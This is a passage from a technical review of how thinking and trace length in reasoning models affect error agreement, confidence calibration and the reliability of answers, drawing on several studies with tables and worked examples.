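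Althoubi measured how often wrong answers coincide. If *n* of the samples for a problem are wrong and *n_a* of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, the collision index is

*C* = Σ_a *n_a*(*n_a* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

The index is the chance that two different wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. Suppose six of the eight samples are wrong and five of those six are identical. The five identical answers contribute 5 × 4 = 20 to the numerator, and the sixth contributes 1 × 0 = 0. The denominator is 6 × 5 = 30, so the index is 20/30, or 0.67. If all six wrong answers were different, the index would be zero.

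The table shows the average index over all problems with at least two wrong samples.

| Test | 8B, thinking off | 8B, thinking on | 32B, thinking off | 32B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

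The index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. If thinking had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten would rise by chance about once in a thousand times. But they are not fully independent, because they involve only two sets of weights. Four of the ten increases also have 95% intervals that include zero, so those comparisons don't establish an increase on their own.

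Thinking also made the models more accurate, so the problems they still got wrong may have been different. On MATH-500, for example, the 8B model had at least two wrong samples on 117 problems with thinking off and on 25 with it on. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems with at least two wrong samples in both modes. One comparison had too few such problems to use. The index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.124, so the change in problems explains little of the effect.

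The mathematics tests are also evidence that a preference for certain option positions isn't the whole explanation. They have no options, yet thinking still cut the number of distinct answers to between 43% and 65% of the number without thinking. This drop is weaker evidence than the collision index, because a model that is right more often will also produce fewer distinct answers.

Identical errors matter most when most samples are wrong. If three of eight samples are right, the right answer wins the vote when the five wrong ones all differ, but loses when they are identical, with 63% agreement on the wrong answer. Thinking also made such cases rarer, reducing the average share of problems with at most three right samples out of eight from 36.9% to 13.6%. That share includes problems with no right samples, where voting cannot help.

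These effects roughly cancelled out in the accuracy of majority votes. On MATH-500, majority votes over eight samples made about a quarter fewer errors than single samples, both for models that reasoned and for models that did not.

The balance was less favourable on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The share of problems that the 8B model got right in at most three samples fell only from 47.0% to 33.9%. The model still answered about a third of the questions wrong in most samples, and its wrong answers to them matched each other more often than before.

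With thinking, agreement also became a slightly worse guide to which answers were right. For the 8B model, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500, and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four tests combined. For the 32B model, it fell by 0.017 on MATH-500 and by 0.063 on the other four. But agreement did better without thinking on only three of the five tests, and the difference disappeared when Althoubi compared all the reasoning models with all the others.

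### Longer reasoning and the "hot mess"

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know how advanced AI systems are likely to fail. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal makes errors with high bias. One that behaves unpredictably, which they call a "hot mess", makes errors with high variance. They measured error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ (squared bias + variance),

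where the sums run over questions. A value of 0 means that the model repeats every error exactly, and a value of 1 means that none of its error is systematic.

They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They generally took at least 30 samples per question. For the science and knowledge questions, they used ten prompts with different worked examples and took three samples from each, so the variance on those questions includes the effect of changing the prompt, unlike the spread in Althoubi's study.

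When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by average reasoning length, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions with longer reasoning. Those questions were also harder, so difficulty could explain the pattern. They therefore split the samples for each GPQA question at the median length. Variance again made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both halves. They found the same pattern on programming tasks when they counted the model's actions instead of its reasoning tokens.

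*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation for the same-question result. A short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can make more of them look plausible. The extra variance would then be a property of the questions and only weak evidence about the model. This objection matters less for recalibration, which needs only a reliable association between trace length and the kind of error, but it is a reason to check whether the association holds on new kinds of questions.

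Error-incoherence is also easy to misread, because it describes the mix of errors, not their number. A model that is almost always right can have high error-incoherence if its few mistakes are random. In a reply under *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, another LessWrong post, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

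Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller share of variance on easy questions but a similar or larger share on the hardest ones, though the trend there was noisy. The result for easy questions fits Tan and colleagues' finding that larger models lose their inconsistent errors first.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Althoubi found that thinking makes wrong answers more alike, while Hägele and colleagues found that longer thinking makes errors more variable. Both results can be true because the studies differed in what they measured and what they changed.

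Suppose a model answers one question many times, with accuracy *a* and collision index *C*. Two samples match if both are right or if both give the same wrong answer, which happens with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)²*C*. The variance is 1 minus this probability, and the total error is 2(1 − *a*). Dividing the variance by the total error gives

variance share = ½ · [(1 + *a*) − (1 − *a*)*C*].

The variance share therefore falls when wrong answers coincide more often, but rises when the model becomes more accurate. If thinking raises accuracy from 20% to 50% and the collision index from 0.4 to 0.6, the variance share rises from 44% to 60%. The errors would then be more concentrated by Althoubi's measure but more incoherent by Hägele and colleagues' measure.

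The formula also applies to the comparison of longer and shorter traces on the same question. If both are equally accurate, a larger variance share for the longer traces must mean that their wrong answers coincide less. This is an approximation, because Hägele and colleagues matched accuracy only on average, and their main results use probabilities for each option and a different error measure. It still suggests that switching thinking on concentrates errors, while thinking for longer than usual on the same question scatters them.

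Changing the thinking budget seems to have an effect more like turning thinking on or off. Larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly reduced the variance share in every model except Sonnet 4. According to the formula, higher accuracy alone would have increased the share, so the remaining wrong answers probably matched each other more often. With larger budgets, the models may instead have solved the questions where their wrong answers varied and still missed those where they repeated the same wrong answer. In either case, measuring agreement would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. This fits the earlier finding that agreement was a weaker signal for gpt-oss-20b at high effort than at low effort.

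Forcing a model to continue after it tries to stop has a different effect. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, did this by blocking the end of the trace and adding the word "Wait". In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the entropy of the sampled answers rose slowly at first and then steeply. This matches the scatter that Hägele and colleagues saw in naturally long traces, but the intervention is artificial, and an ordinary effort setting may work differently.

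### Is disagreement a better warning on long traces?

If errors on long traces vary more between samples, disagreement should reveal a larger share of them. This is an inference from the results above, since neither Althoubi nor Hägele and colleagues report separately for long and short traces how well agreement predicts errors.

The inference could fail if samples also disagree on many questions where the most common answer is right. On a hard question, a model may reason for a long time and reach the right answer in only five of eight samples. The table shows three invented groups of 100 questions each.

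| Traces | Wrong answers with disagreement | Right answers with disagreement | Error rate when samples disagree | Error rate when samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 of 10 | 4 of 90 | 33% | 9% |
| Long, right answers mostly stable | 20 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 74% | 14% |
| Long, right answers often unstable | 20 of 30 | 35 of 70 | 36% | 22% |

Samples disagree on two thirds of the errors in each of the two long-trace groups, compared with a fifth in the short-trace group. In the long group where right answers are mostly stable, the error rate is 60 points higher when samples disagree than when they agree. In the long group where right answers are often unstable, it is only 14 points higher. The difference on short traces is 24 points, so disagreement is a stronger warning in the first long group than on short traces, and a weaker one in the second.

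An analyst could test this by sampling several answers to each of a set of graded questions, using one model at a fixed thinking budget. The budget has to stay fixed because changing it may concentrate errors on fewer answers while longer traces spread them out. The analyst would split the questions into two halves by the median trace length of their samples, then compare the error rates of questions with and without disagreement in each half. If the gap is clearly larger in the half with longer traces, and remains so on new questions, a correction should give agreement more weight as traces get longer.

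## Does more thinking make stated confidence better calibrated?

A few hundred tokens of thinking usually make stated confidence more informative. Beyond that, the gains are smaller and less consistent, and models often remain overconfident even at high effort. More thinking sometimes makes calibration worse, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved logic puzzles.

### The overconfidence gap

The overconfidence gap at a thinking budget *B* is the model's mean confidence minus its accuracy:

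gap(*B*) = conf(*B*) − acc(*B*).

Suppose a model with a low thinking budget states 80% confidence on average but is right 50% of the time, a gap of 30 points. With a high budget, it states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, so the gap shrinks to 20 points even though confidence has risen. The gap would widen only if confidence rose more than accuracy.

Unlike ECE, the gap shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but it can be zero when large errors in opposite directions cancel. In ECE, errors cancel only within a bin, so ECE is never smaller than the gap's absolute value on the same answers.

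### What a few hundred tokens of thinking add

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1-32B 270 questions, mostly on facts and mathematics, with thinking budgets from zero to about 3,500 tokens. They cut the reasoning off when the budget ran out and added the word "Wait" if the model tried to stop early. Without thinking, the model's stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of thinking, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

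On the 126 questions about facts, 200 tokens of thinking raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but barely changed accuracy, so better answers alone don't explain the improvement.

These gains are in discrimination, and calibration was still poor. Average confidence was 95% on right answers and 80% on wrong ones. With 63% of answers right, those figures imply a mean confidence of about 89%, roughly 26 points above accuracy.

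Podolak and Verma also compared thinking with repeated sampling, using about 220 tokens per question for each. Semantic entropy over ten short answers predicted errors better, with an AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.72 for stated confidence after 200 tokens of thinking. But the most common of the ten answers was right only 37% of the time, compared with 55% for the answer after thinking.

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the calibration of six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with that of non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of 1,000 questions. They report that the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their full results contain a fourth exception, in which a DeepSeek model had a worse ECE than its counterpart on a mathematics test (0.105 versus 0.094).

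Most of these pairs also differ in training, so tests that vary the thinking within one model are more informative. Yoon and colleagues stopped traces after each tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence each time. On two sets of factual questions, the reasoning models' calibration generally improved steadily as the trace went on, while their accuracy stayed fairly stable. Non-reasoning models showed no consistent improvement in calibration.

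To find out which parts of the trace mattered, they had GPT-4.1 remove one kind of content at a time from the traces of DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They then asked the DeepSeek model for a new answer and confidence based on each edited trace. The table shows the results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| Trace | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
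| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without backtracking and alternative answers | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

With backtracking and alternatives edited out of its traces, the model was just as accurate, but its ECE was about as high as with no trace at all. The model therefore seems to base its confidence partly on the doubts and alternatives in its own trace. Podolak and Verma similarly found that a separate model could reconstruct very similar confidences from the text of DeepSeek's traces alone. However, the editing also shortened the traces, so the editing experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of their content from that of their length.

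Removing the hedging phrases raised ECE but also AUROC. Without them, the model stated either 95% or 65% confidence in almost every answer. Both figures were too high, but answers at 95% were generally right and those at 65% were generally wrong.

The benefit for calibration also depended on how Yoon and colleagues asked for confidence. In the main experiment, models chose from ten labelled ranges, such as "highly likely" for 80% to 90%. When the models had to give a plain number instead, the reasoning models had a higher ECE than their non-reasoning counterparts in three of four pairs on the harder set of factual questions. In one pair, the reasoning model's ECE was 0.306, compared with 0.217 for its counterpart. All four reasoning models still had the higher AUROC.

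### Raising the effort level

Users of current reasoning models more often choose between effort levels than between some thinking and none. For that choice, the evidence that more thinking improves calibration is weaker. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to think longer by adding "Wait" to finished traces, calibration did not reliably improve further.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions that they have kept private. They ran GPT-5 three times at each of three effort levels, with the following average results.

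| GPT-5 effort | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 |

The Brier score was 14% lower at high effort than at low effort, but standard effort did slightly better than high. ECE hardly changed, and its differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Accuracy hardly changed either, so most of the improvement in the Brier score probably came from better discrimination. The benchmark may understate the value of effort, because more thinking cannot help with the quarter of its questions that are unknowable by design, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

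*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests calibration on forecasts of quantities. It has 1,000 questions about future figures, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. Models were asked for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The table shows how often the ranges contained it at each effort level.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
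| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% |

All the models were overconfident at every effort level, since their ranges contained the truth less than 90% of the time. Higher effort brought Opus 4.5 about seven points closer to 90%, and the other Claude model and Gemini two or three points closer. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort, but the differences between its effort levels are small enough to be due to chance. Model choice mattered more than effort level, as GPT-5.1 at low effort had better coverage than any of the others at high effort.

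A model can raise its coverage by giving wider ranges. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore also used a score that adds the width of each range, on a logarithmic scale, to a penalty of 20 times the distance by which the range misses the truth. Opus 4.5's score improved from 7.45 at low effort to 6.74 at high effort (lower is better), so its better coverage outweighed any extra width. However, Hobor and colleagues found no consistent effect of effort in their study of interval estimates.

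Jurayj and colleagues measured confidence by the token probabilities of the final answer instead of asking the model to state it. As they raised the thinking budget from 500 to 8,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-32B's average confidence in its right answers rose, even though it also solved more problems.

Accuracy above strict thresholds sometimes dropped, which could mean that confidence was too high at larger budgets. If confidence is calibrated, at least 95% of the answers above a 95% threshold should be right on average. But with only 30 problems, one or two errors could produce such a drop.

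### Overconfidence about scientific evidence

The best-known evidence that thinking harms calibration is *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). Reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, label many statements with "low", "medium", "high" or "very high" confidence, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. The researchers hid the labels of 300 statements and asked models to supply them. They converted the labels to a scale from 0 to 3 and compared each model's average with the scientists'.

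Gemini 2.5 Flash was 6% overconfident by this measure without thinking and 21.3% overconfident with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. On a second task, which asked how firmly experts had linked substances and exposures to cancer, its overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

The model guessed 41.7% of the climate labels correctly without thinking. Its accuracy rose to 45.0% with a small thinking budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the largest budget of 24,576 tokens. With web search, accuracy rose to 88.3%, perhaps partly because the labelled reports are online.

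This task does not measure the overconfidence gap, because Lacombe and colleagues did not ask the model how likely its guesses were to be right. They count the model as overconfident if it guesses "high" for a statement that scientists gave medium confidence, even though the model might assign only a 40% chance to that guess being right. Their results suggest that moderate amounts of thinking made the model overstate the strength of scientific evidence, which could mislead someone who asks how settled a claim is. But they don't show whether the model became worse at judging its own answers.

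### Confidence before and after thinking

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with three separate requests per problem. In the first, without attempting the problem, the models estimated their chance of solving it. In the second, they worked through it step by step. In the third, they saw the question with their answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

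| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

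Solving the problem made little difference to calibration on trivia and seems to have improved it on mathematics. The largest changes came on the 400 logic puzzles, where GPT-5.4 became much better calibrated and Claude much worse. Both changes are well outside the margins of error. Kale suggests that writing out the reasoning sometimes creates false certainty, but in a sample of 200 wrong answers from both models, confidence usually fell after the model answered.

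The study limited each response to 450 tokens, which may have cut off some puzzle solutions. It therefore tests the effect of a short written solution, and a model with a large thinking budget might behave differently.

Finlay and colleagues distinguish the first estimate, which is about the question, from the second, which is about the particular answer. A model can be perfectly calibrated on both, so thinking can be useful even if it doesn't lower ECE.

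Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 questions. After thinking, it judges 50 of its answers sound, and 45 of those are right. It judges the other 50 doubtful, and 15 of those are right. The table compares three ways the model could state its confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before thinking, 60% for every question | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
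| After thinking, 90% if sound and 30% if doubtful | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| After thinking, 95% if sound and 60% if doubtful | 0.175 | 0.196 | 0.81 |

In the last row, thinking made ECE much worse but made the confidence more useful, as the lower Brier score and higher AUROC show. Recalibration could turn the last row into the middle one, but it could not improve the first row. Claude's confidence on logic, however, really did get worse, because its AUROC fell and its Brier score rose from 0.316 to 0.456.

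Finlay and colleagues used the distinction to train models. Before thinking, the models were rewarded for stating confidence that matched the share of sampled attempts that were right. After thinking, they were rewarded for confidence that matched whether the particular answer was right. On kinds of questions that were not in the training data, thinking moved the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence slightly in the right direction. Its confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when the answer was wrong.

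Using the right target mattered most on unfamiliar questions. When the researchers swapped the two targets, the 30-billion-parameter model's ECE on GPQA rose from 0.025 to 0.143. On math problems similar to those in training, the smaller model did slightly better with the targets swapped.

### Can a model talk itself into an answer?

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that thinking could cause overconfidence through hypothesis lock-in. In this account, a language model settles on a hypothesis at the start of its trace. Each later token depends on the text so far, so the model becomes increasingly likely to write text that supports this hypothesis. It then wrongly treats the consistency of its trace as evidence that the answer is right.

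Let ε be the chance that the first hypothesis is wrong, and *C_B* the share of the first *B* tokens that support it. If an increasing function *g* turns this share into stated confidence, then

gap(*B*) = E[*g*(*C_B*)] − (1 − ε).

The model never revises its first hypothesis, so accuracy stays at 1 − ε, where ε is the probability that this hypothesis is wrong. Confidence, however, rises with the thinking budget. If ε is 30% and confidence rises from 70% to 95%, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from zero to 25 points.

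Hiremath and Hiremath predict that ECE follows a U shape as the budget grows, falling at first because reasoning corrects simple mistakes, then rising once the model has locked in to its first hypothesis. Lock-in explains only the rise, since correcting a mistake would mean giving up that hypothesis.

They tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with 47 trick questions. They varied the thinking budget through instructions, which ranged from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. Only 42% of the responses were usable, and uncertain responses may have been the most likely to be unusable.

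| Reasoning | ECE | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 | 0.493 |
| Light | 0.104 | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| Medium | 0.050 | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| Heavy | 0.015 | 0.245 |

The ECE values rise and then fall, forming an inverted U rather than a U. They are also inconsistent with the gaps, because ECE is never smaller than the gap on the same answers. With heavy reasoning, the model stated about 98.4% confidence on average and was right 73.9% of the time, so its ECE must have been at least 0.245. If the gaps are correct, heavy reasoning halved the model's overconfidence, which is the opposite of what lock-in predicts.

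Lock-in may still happen on some questions. Llama gave the same wrong answer to a syllogism question with full confidence, both without reasoning and with light reasoning. Yoon and colleagues' edited traces test this better, because removing the alternatives left only text that supported the final answer. The model was poorly calibrated with these traces, as we would expect from lock-in, but its calibration was hardly worse than with no trace. It was well calibrated on the same questions with its original traces, which included alternatives. A long trace may therefore harm calibration mainly when the model never seriously considers another answer.

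Hiremath and Hiremath also propose a rule that stops the model's thinking once its stated confidence exceeds the agreement among several samples by a set margin. They have not tested the rule, and they acknowledge that it would fail when every sample gives the same wrong answer.

### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. Thinking improved discrimination in most of the comparisons, including five of the six in Kale's study, but its effect on ECE was mixed. The reason may be that thinking gives a model information about its answer without improving how it turns that information into a number. Switching from labelled ranges to plain numbers removed much of the benefit for ECE but left the benefit for AUROC, which fits this explanation.

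The task matters because it determines how much thinking can raise accuracy. On mathematics, a model can keep stating high confidence and still become less overconfident, because it gets more answers right. On factual questions, accuracy hardly changes, so the model becomes less overconfident only if it finds reasons to doubt its answers. Thinking may be riskier on trick questions and logic puzzles, because a model can write a convincing argument for a wrong answer. But calibration changed in opposite directions for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same puzzles, so the type of task can't fully explain the effect.

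Training probably accounts for some of the differences between models. Finlay and colleagues started several training runs from the same 30-billion-parameter model, which had an ECE of 0.248 on GPQA. Rewarding only right answers raised the ECE to 0.400, while also rewarding calibrated confidence lowered it to 0.025. Developers rarely publish enough about their training for a user to predict whether it made a given model better or worse calibrated.

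The effect of more thinking also depends on how much the model already does. Accuracy often rises quickly over the first few hundred tokens and then levels off. If confidence keeps rising after that, the gap between confidence and accuracy widens again, though the model is still better calibrated than with no thinking. Comparing zero tokens with 500 would then show better calibration, while comparing medium effort with high effort would show worse calibration.

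Testing this would mean running one model on the same large set of graded questions at several thinking budgets and reporting the gap, ECE and AUROC at each. The GPT-5 results of ffrench-Constant and colleagues come closest, but they cover only 200 questions and a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Until there is such a test on current models, researchers need to measure whether more thinking improves or worsens calibration for each model and kind of question, and a correction fitted at one effort level may be wrong at another.

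## Does a longer reasoning trace mean a less reliable answer?

At a fixed effort setting, answers that follow longer traces are usually less reliable, partly because hard questions lead to longer reasoning. Trace length predicts errors well on open-ended mathematics but only moderately on multiple-choice questions. Length does not itself cause the errors. Models' stated confidence is already lower after long traces, so a correction for length should adjust only for the drop in reliability that stated confidence does not already reflect.

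### Why budget and length point in opposite directions

A larger thinking budget can raise accuracy even though, at any one budget, answers with longer traces are less likely to be correct. The table shows this with invented results for 100 questions.

| Budget | Questions | Average trace | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 easy | 500 tokens | 46 |
| Low | 50 hard | 2,000 tokens | 15 |
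| High | 50 easy | 1,000 tokens | 48 |
| High | 50 hard | 8,000 tokens | 25 |

The high budget raises accuracy from 61% to 73% and helps on both easy and hard questions. At either budget, however, longer traces are less accurate because they come from the hard questions. A trace of 1,500 tokens is fairly long at the low budget but short at the high one, so an analyst using length as a warning sign should compare only traces from the same model at the same setting.

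*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) examined versions of Qwen3-8B adapted for shorter reasoning. Wrong answers tended to have longer traces than correct ones on all three of the paper's datasets, and on MATH-500, traces got longer as problems got harder.

### How much length reveals

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, compared trace length with stated confidence in six open reasoning models, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. All six derive from Qwen2.5, so they could be compared with Qwen2.5 models that had no reasoning training. The researchers used ten datasets, mostly of factual, medical and general knowledge questions, and asked the models for their confidence in three ways.

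In every model, length and stated confidence had average AUROCs within about 0.03 of each other. In OpenThinker2, one of the larger models, length averaged 0.728, ranging from 0.616 on SuperGPQA's graduate-level questions to 0.810 on trivia. Length worked about as well when the prompt did not ask for confidence.

Adding confidence and trace length worked better than using either alone. Devic and colleagues rescaled both to have the same average and spread within each dataset, then added them, counting shorter traces as more confident. The sum had the best AUROC in 110 of 120 combinations of large model, dataset and prompt. Because the sum only ranks answers, a user would still have to recalibrate it to get a probability.

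Length also helped predict correctness beyond what stated confidence did. Among OpenThinker2's answers with the same stated confidence, those with shorter traces were more often right. This comparison pooled all ten datasets, so length may partly have reflected which dataset a question came from. But the sum also did better within individual datasets, where this explanation does not apply.

### Difficulty and habits from training

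If traces are longer only because the questions are harder, length should not predict errors among equally difficult questions. Devic and colleagues tested this with OpenThinker2 on 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty, and length still predicted errors better than chance within each level. The control is imperfect because a question that GPT-4o rates as average may be unusually hard for OpenThinker2. Length and stated confidence both tended to predict errors less well on the hardest questions, which the model often got wrong.

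Another possible explanation is a side effect of training. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models, divides each answer's reward signal by the answer's length. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which could train a model to write longer answers when it is wrong. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division, and tested both resulting models on the ten datasets.

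| Training | Average AUROC of length | Average AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning training | 0.558 | 0.618 |
| GRPO | 0.585 | 0.559 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.591 | 0.569 |

Length became slightly more informative after both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, so the division by length cannot be the whole cause. Stated confidence got worse in both cases. The division may still affect the longest traces. On trivia questions, wrong traces were on average 3.6 times as long as right ones after GRPO, but only 1.3 times as long after Dr. GRPO.

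### Mathematics and multiple choice

Althoubi disputes the claim that length becomes a strong signal only through reasoning training. In the experiment described earlier, length predicted errors on MATH-500 about equally well in models with and without this training.

| Model | AUROC of length on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, no reasoning training | 0.929 |
| Gemma-3-12B, no reasoning training | 0.893 |
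| Olmo-3-Think-7B | 0.897 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 0.838 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.854 |

The average AUROC was 0.872 for the models that reasoned and 0.878 for the others, although Althoubi had predicted in writing that the reasoning models would show the stronger link. Switching thinking on raised the AUROC slightly in both Qwen3 models, but a model with no reasoning training had the highest AUROC.

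Across all the models, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on the open-ended mathematics tests and from 0.521 to 0.798 on the multiple-choice tests. Althoubi attributes the difference to the answer format. Answer length varies widely with problem difficulty on competition mathematics, but much less on multiple-choice questions. Most of the figures Devic and colleagues report fall within the multiple-choice range.

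Format may not be the only reason. All of Althoubi's open-ended questions were mathematics, and the multiple-choice ones mostly tested science and general knowledge, so the study cannot separate the effects of format and subject. Lucky guesses also limit the AUROC of any signal on multiple-choice questions. The two studies are compatible if reasoning training makes length more informative on knowledge questions but isn't needed for length to be informative on mathematics.

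Some of the strongest results on mathematics may also come from traces that were cut off at the token limit. On AIME problems with thinking on, Qwen3-8B reached its limit of 32,768 tokens in 9.2% of samples and answered 27.8% of samples incorrectly. If every cut-off trace led to a wrong answer, these traces made up a third of the errors. A user can see when a trace hits the limit and can distrust its answer without a statistical correction. On MATH-500, fewer than 1% of samples hit the limit, so cut-off traces explain little of the signal there.

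### Forking tokens and hedging words

Devic and colleagues attribute the signal to "forking tokens", points where the model gives substantial probability to several possible next tokens. Words such as "maybe" and "wait" often appear at these points. In two reasoning models, longer traces tended to contain more forking tokens, with a median rank correlation above 0.8 across the datasets.

For OpenThinker2, counting the 50 tokens with the highest entropy gave an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length and 0.739 for the two combined. The counts and length therefore carry nearly the same information. Counting just one word did almost as well. The best word was "maybe" in seven of the ten datasets, although the researchers picked the best word for each dataset after seeing the results.

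Althoubi argues that counting such words is mostly an indirect way of measuring length. On MATH-500, the number of hedging expressions in Qwen3-8B's answers had an AUROC of 0.807. Althoubi then ranked the answers by length and by hedging, and removed the part of the hedging rank that length predicted. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance.

This adjustment can't show whether a trace contains many hedges because it is long, or is long because the model kept generating reasons to doubt its answer. In the second case, removing the effect of length also removes the effect of doubt. The result for Gemma-3-12B is also odd. If hedging were only a proxy for length, its AUROC should be near 0.5 after the adjustment. Instead, the AUROC fell from 0.467 to 0.148, which would make hedging a strong sign of a *right* answer.

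Other evidence suggests that hedging sometimes adds information beyond trace length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts by the same model on the same puzzle, with trace length held constant. On H-ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, wrong attempts contained more hedging per 1,000 characters. On another set of tasks, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether hedging differed. *SELFDOUBT* reports that traces without any hedging ended in right answers 96% of the time across seven models and three sets of questions. Those traces were probably also short, however, so this figure alone does not show whether hedging adds information beyond length.

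The dispute matters less for closed models, whose users may see only a token count.

### Longer than usual for the same question

Comparing repeated samples of the same question is a better control for difficulty. In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) took ten samples for each of 150 mathematics problems from two small versions of DeepSeek-R1. On problems that the model got right in some samples and wrong in others, the wrong samples were longer on average by 5,541 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model.

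Difficulty therefore cannot fully explain the gap, at least for these models. Part of the gap may come from failed traces that never stopped. Yi and colleagues show one trace from the smaller model, with a budget of 16,000 tokens, that broke down into strings of "Wait" and stray words. A few such traces would considerably raise the average length of wrong samples.

By contrast, when Hägele and colleagues split repeated samples of GPQA questions at their median length, accuracy was similar in the longer and shorter halves. They used different models and multiple-choice questions, and either difference could matter. Accuracy may also peak at a middle length, a pattern that splitting at the median can hide. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared the length of each trace with the typical length of right answers to the same question. On questions the model solved only some of the time, accuracy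 peaked at or slightly below that length and fell for much shorter or longer traces.

On the other questions in that study, accuracy stayed high for easy questions and low for the hardest ones at almost any length. A correction that subtracts the same number of points for every extra 1,000 tokens would therefore be wrong for many questions.

The two comparisons also suit different users. Someone with a single answer can only compare its trace with traces from other questions, so difficulty is a useful part of the signal. Someone with several answers to the same question can also see which traces are unusually long for that question.

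### Lengthening a trace without adding information

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested how much various signals of uncertainty depend on trace length. They ran three open reasoning models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, on four sets of 1,000 questions and excluded answers that hit the token limit. The AUROC of length averaged 0.686, about the same as in the earlier invented example, where 92% of answers with short traces and 68% of those with long traces were right. The median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the dataset.

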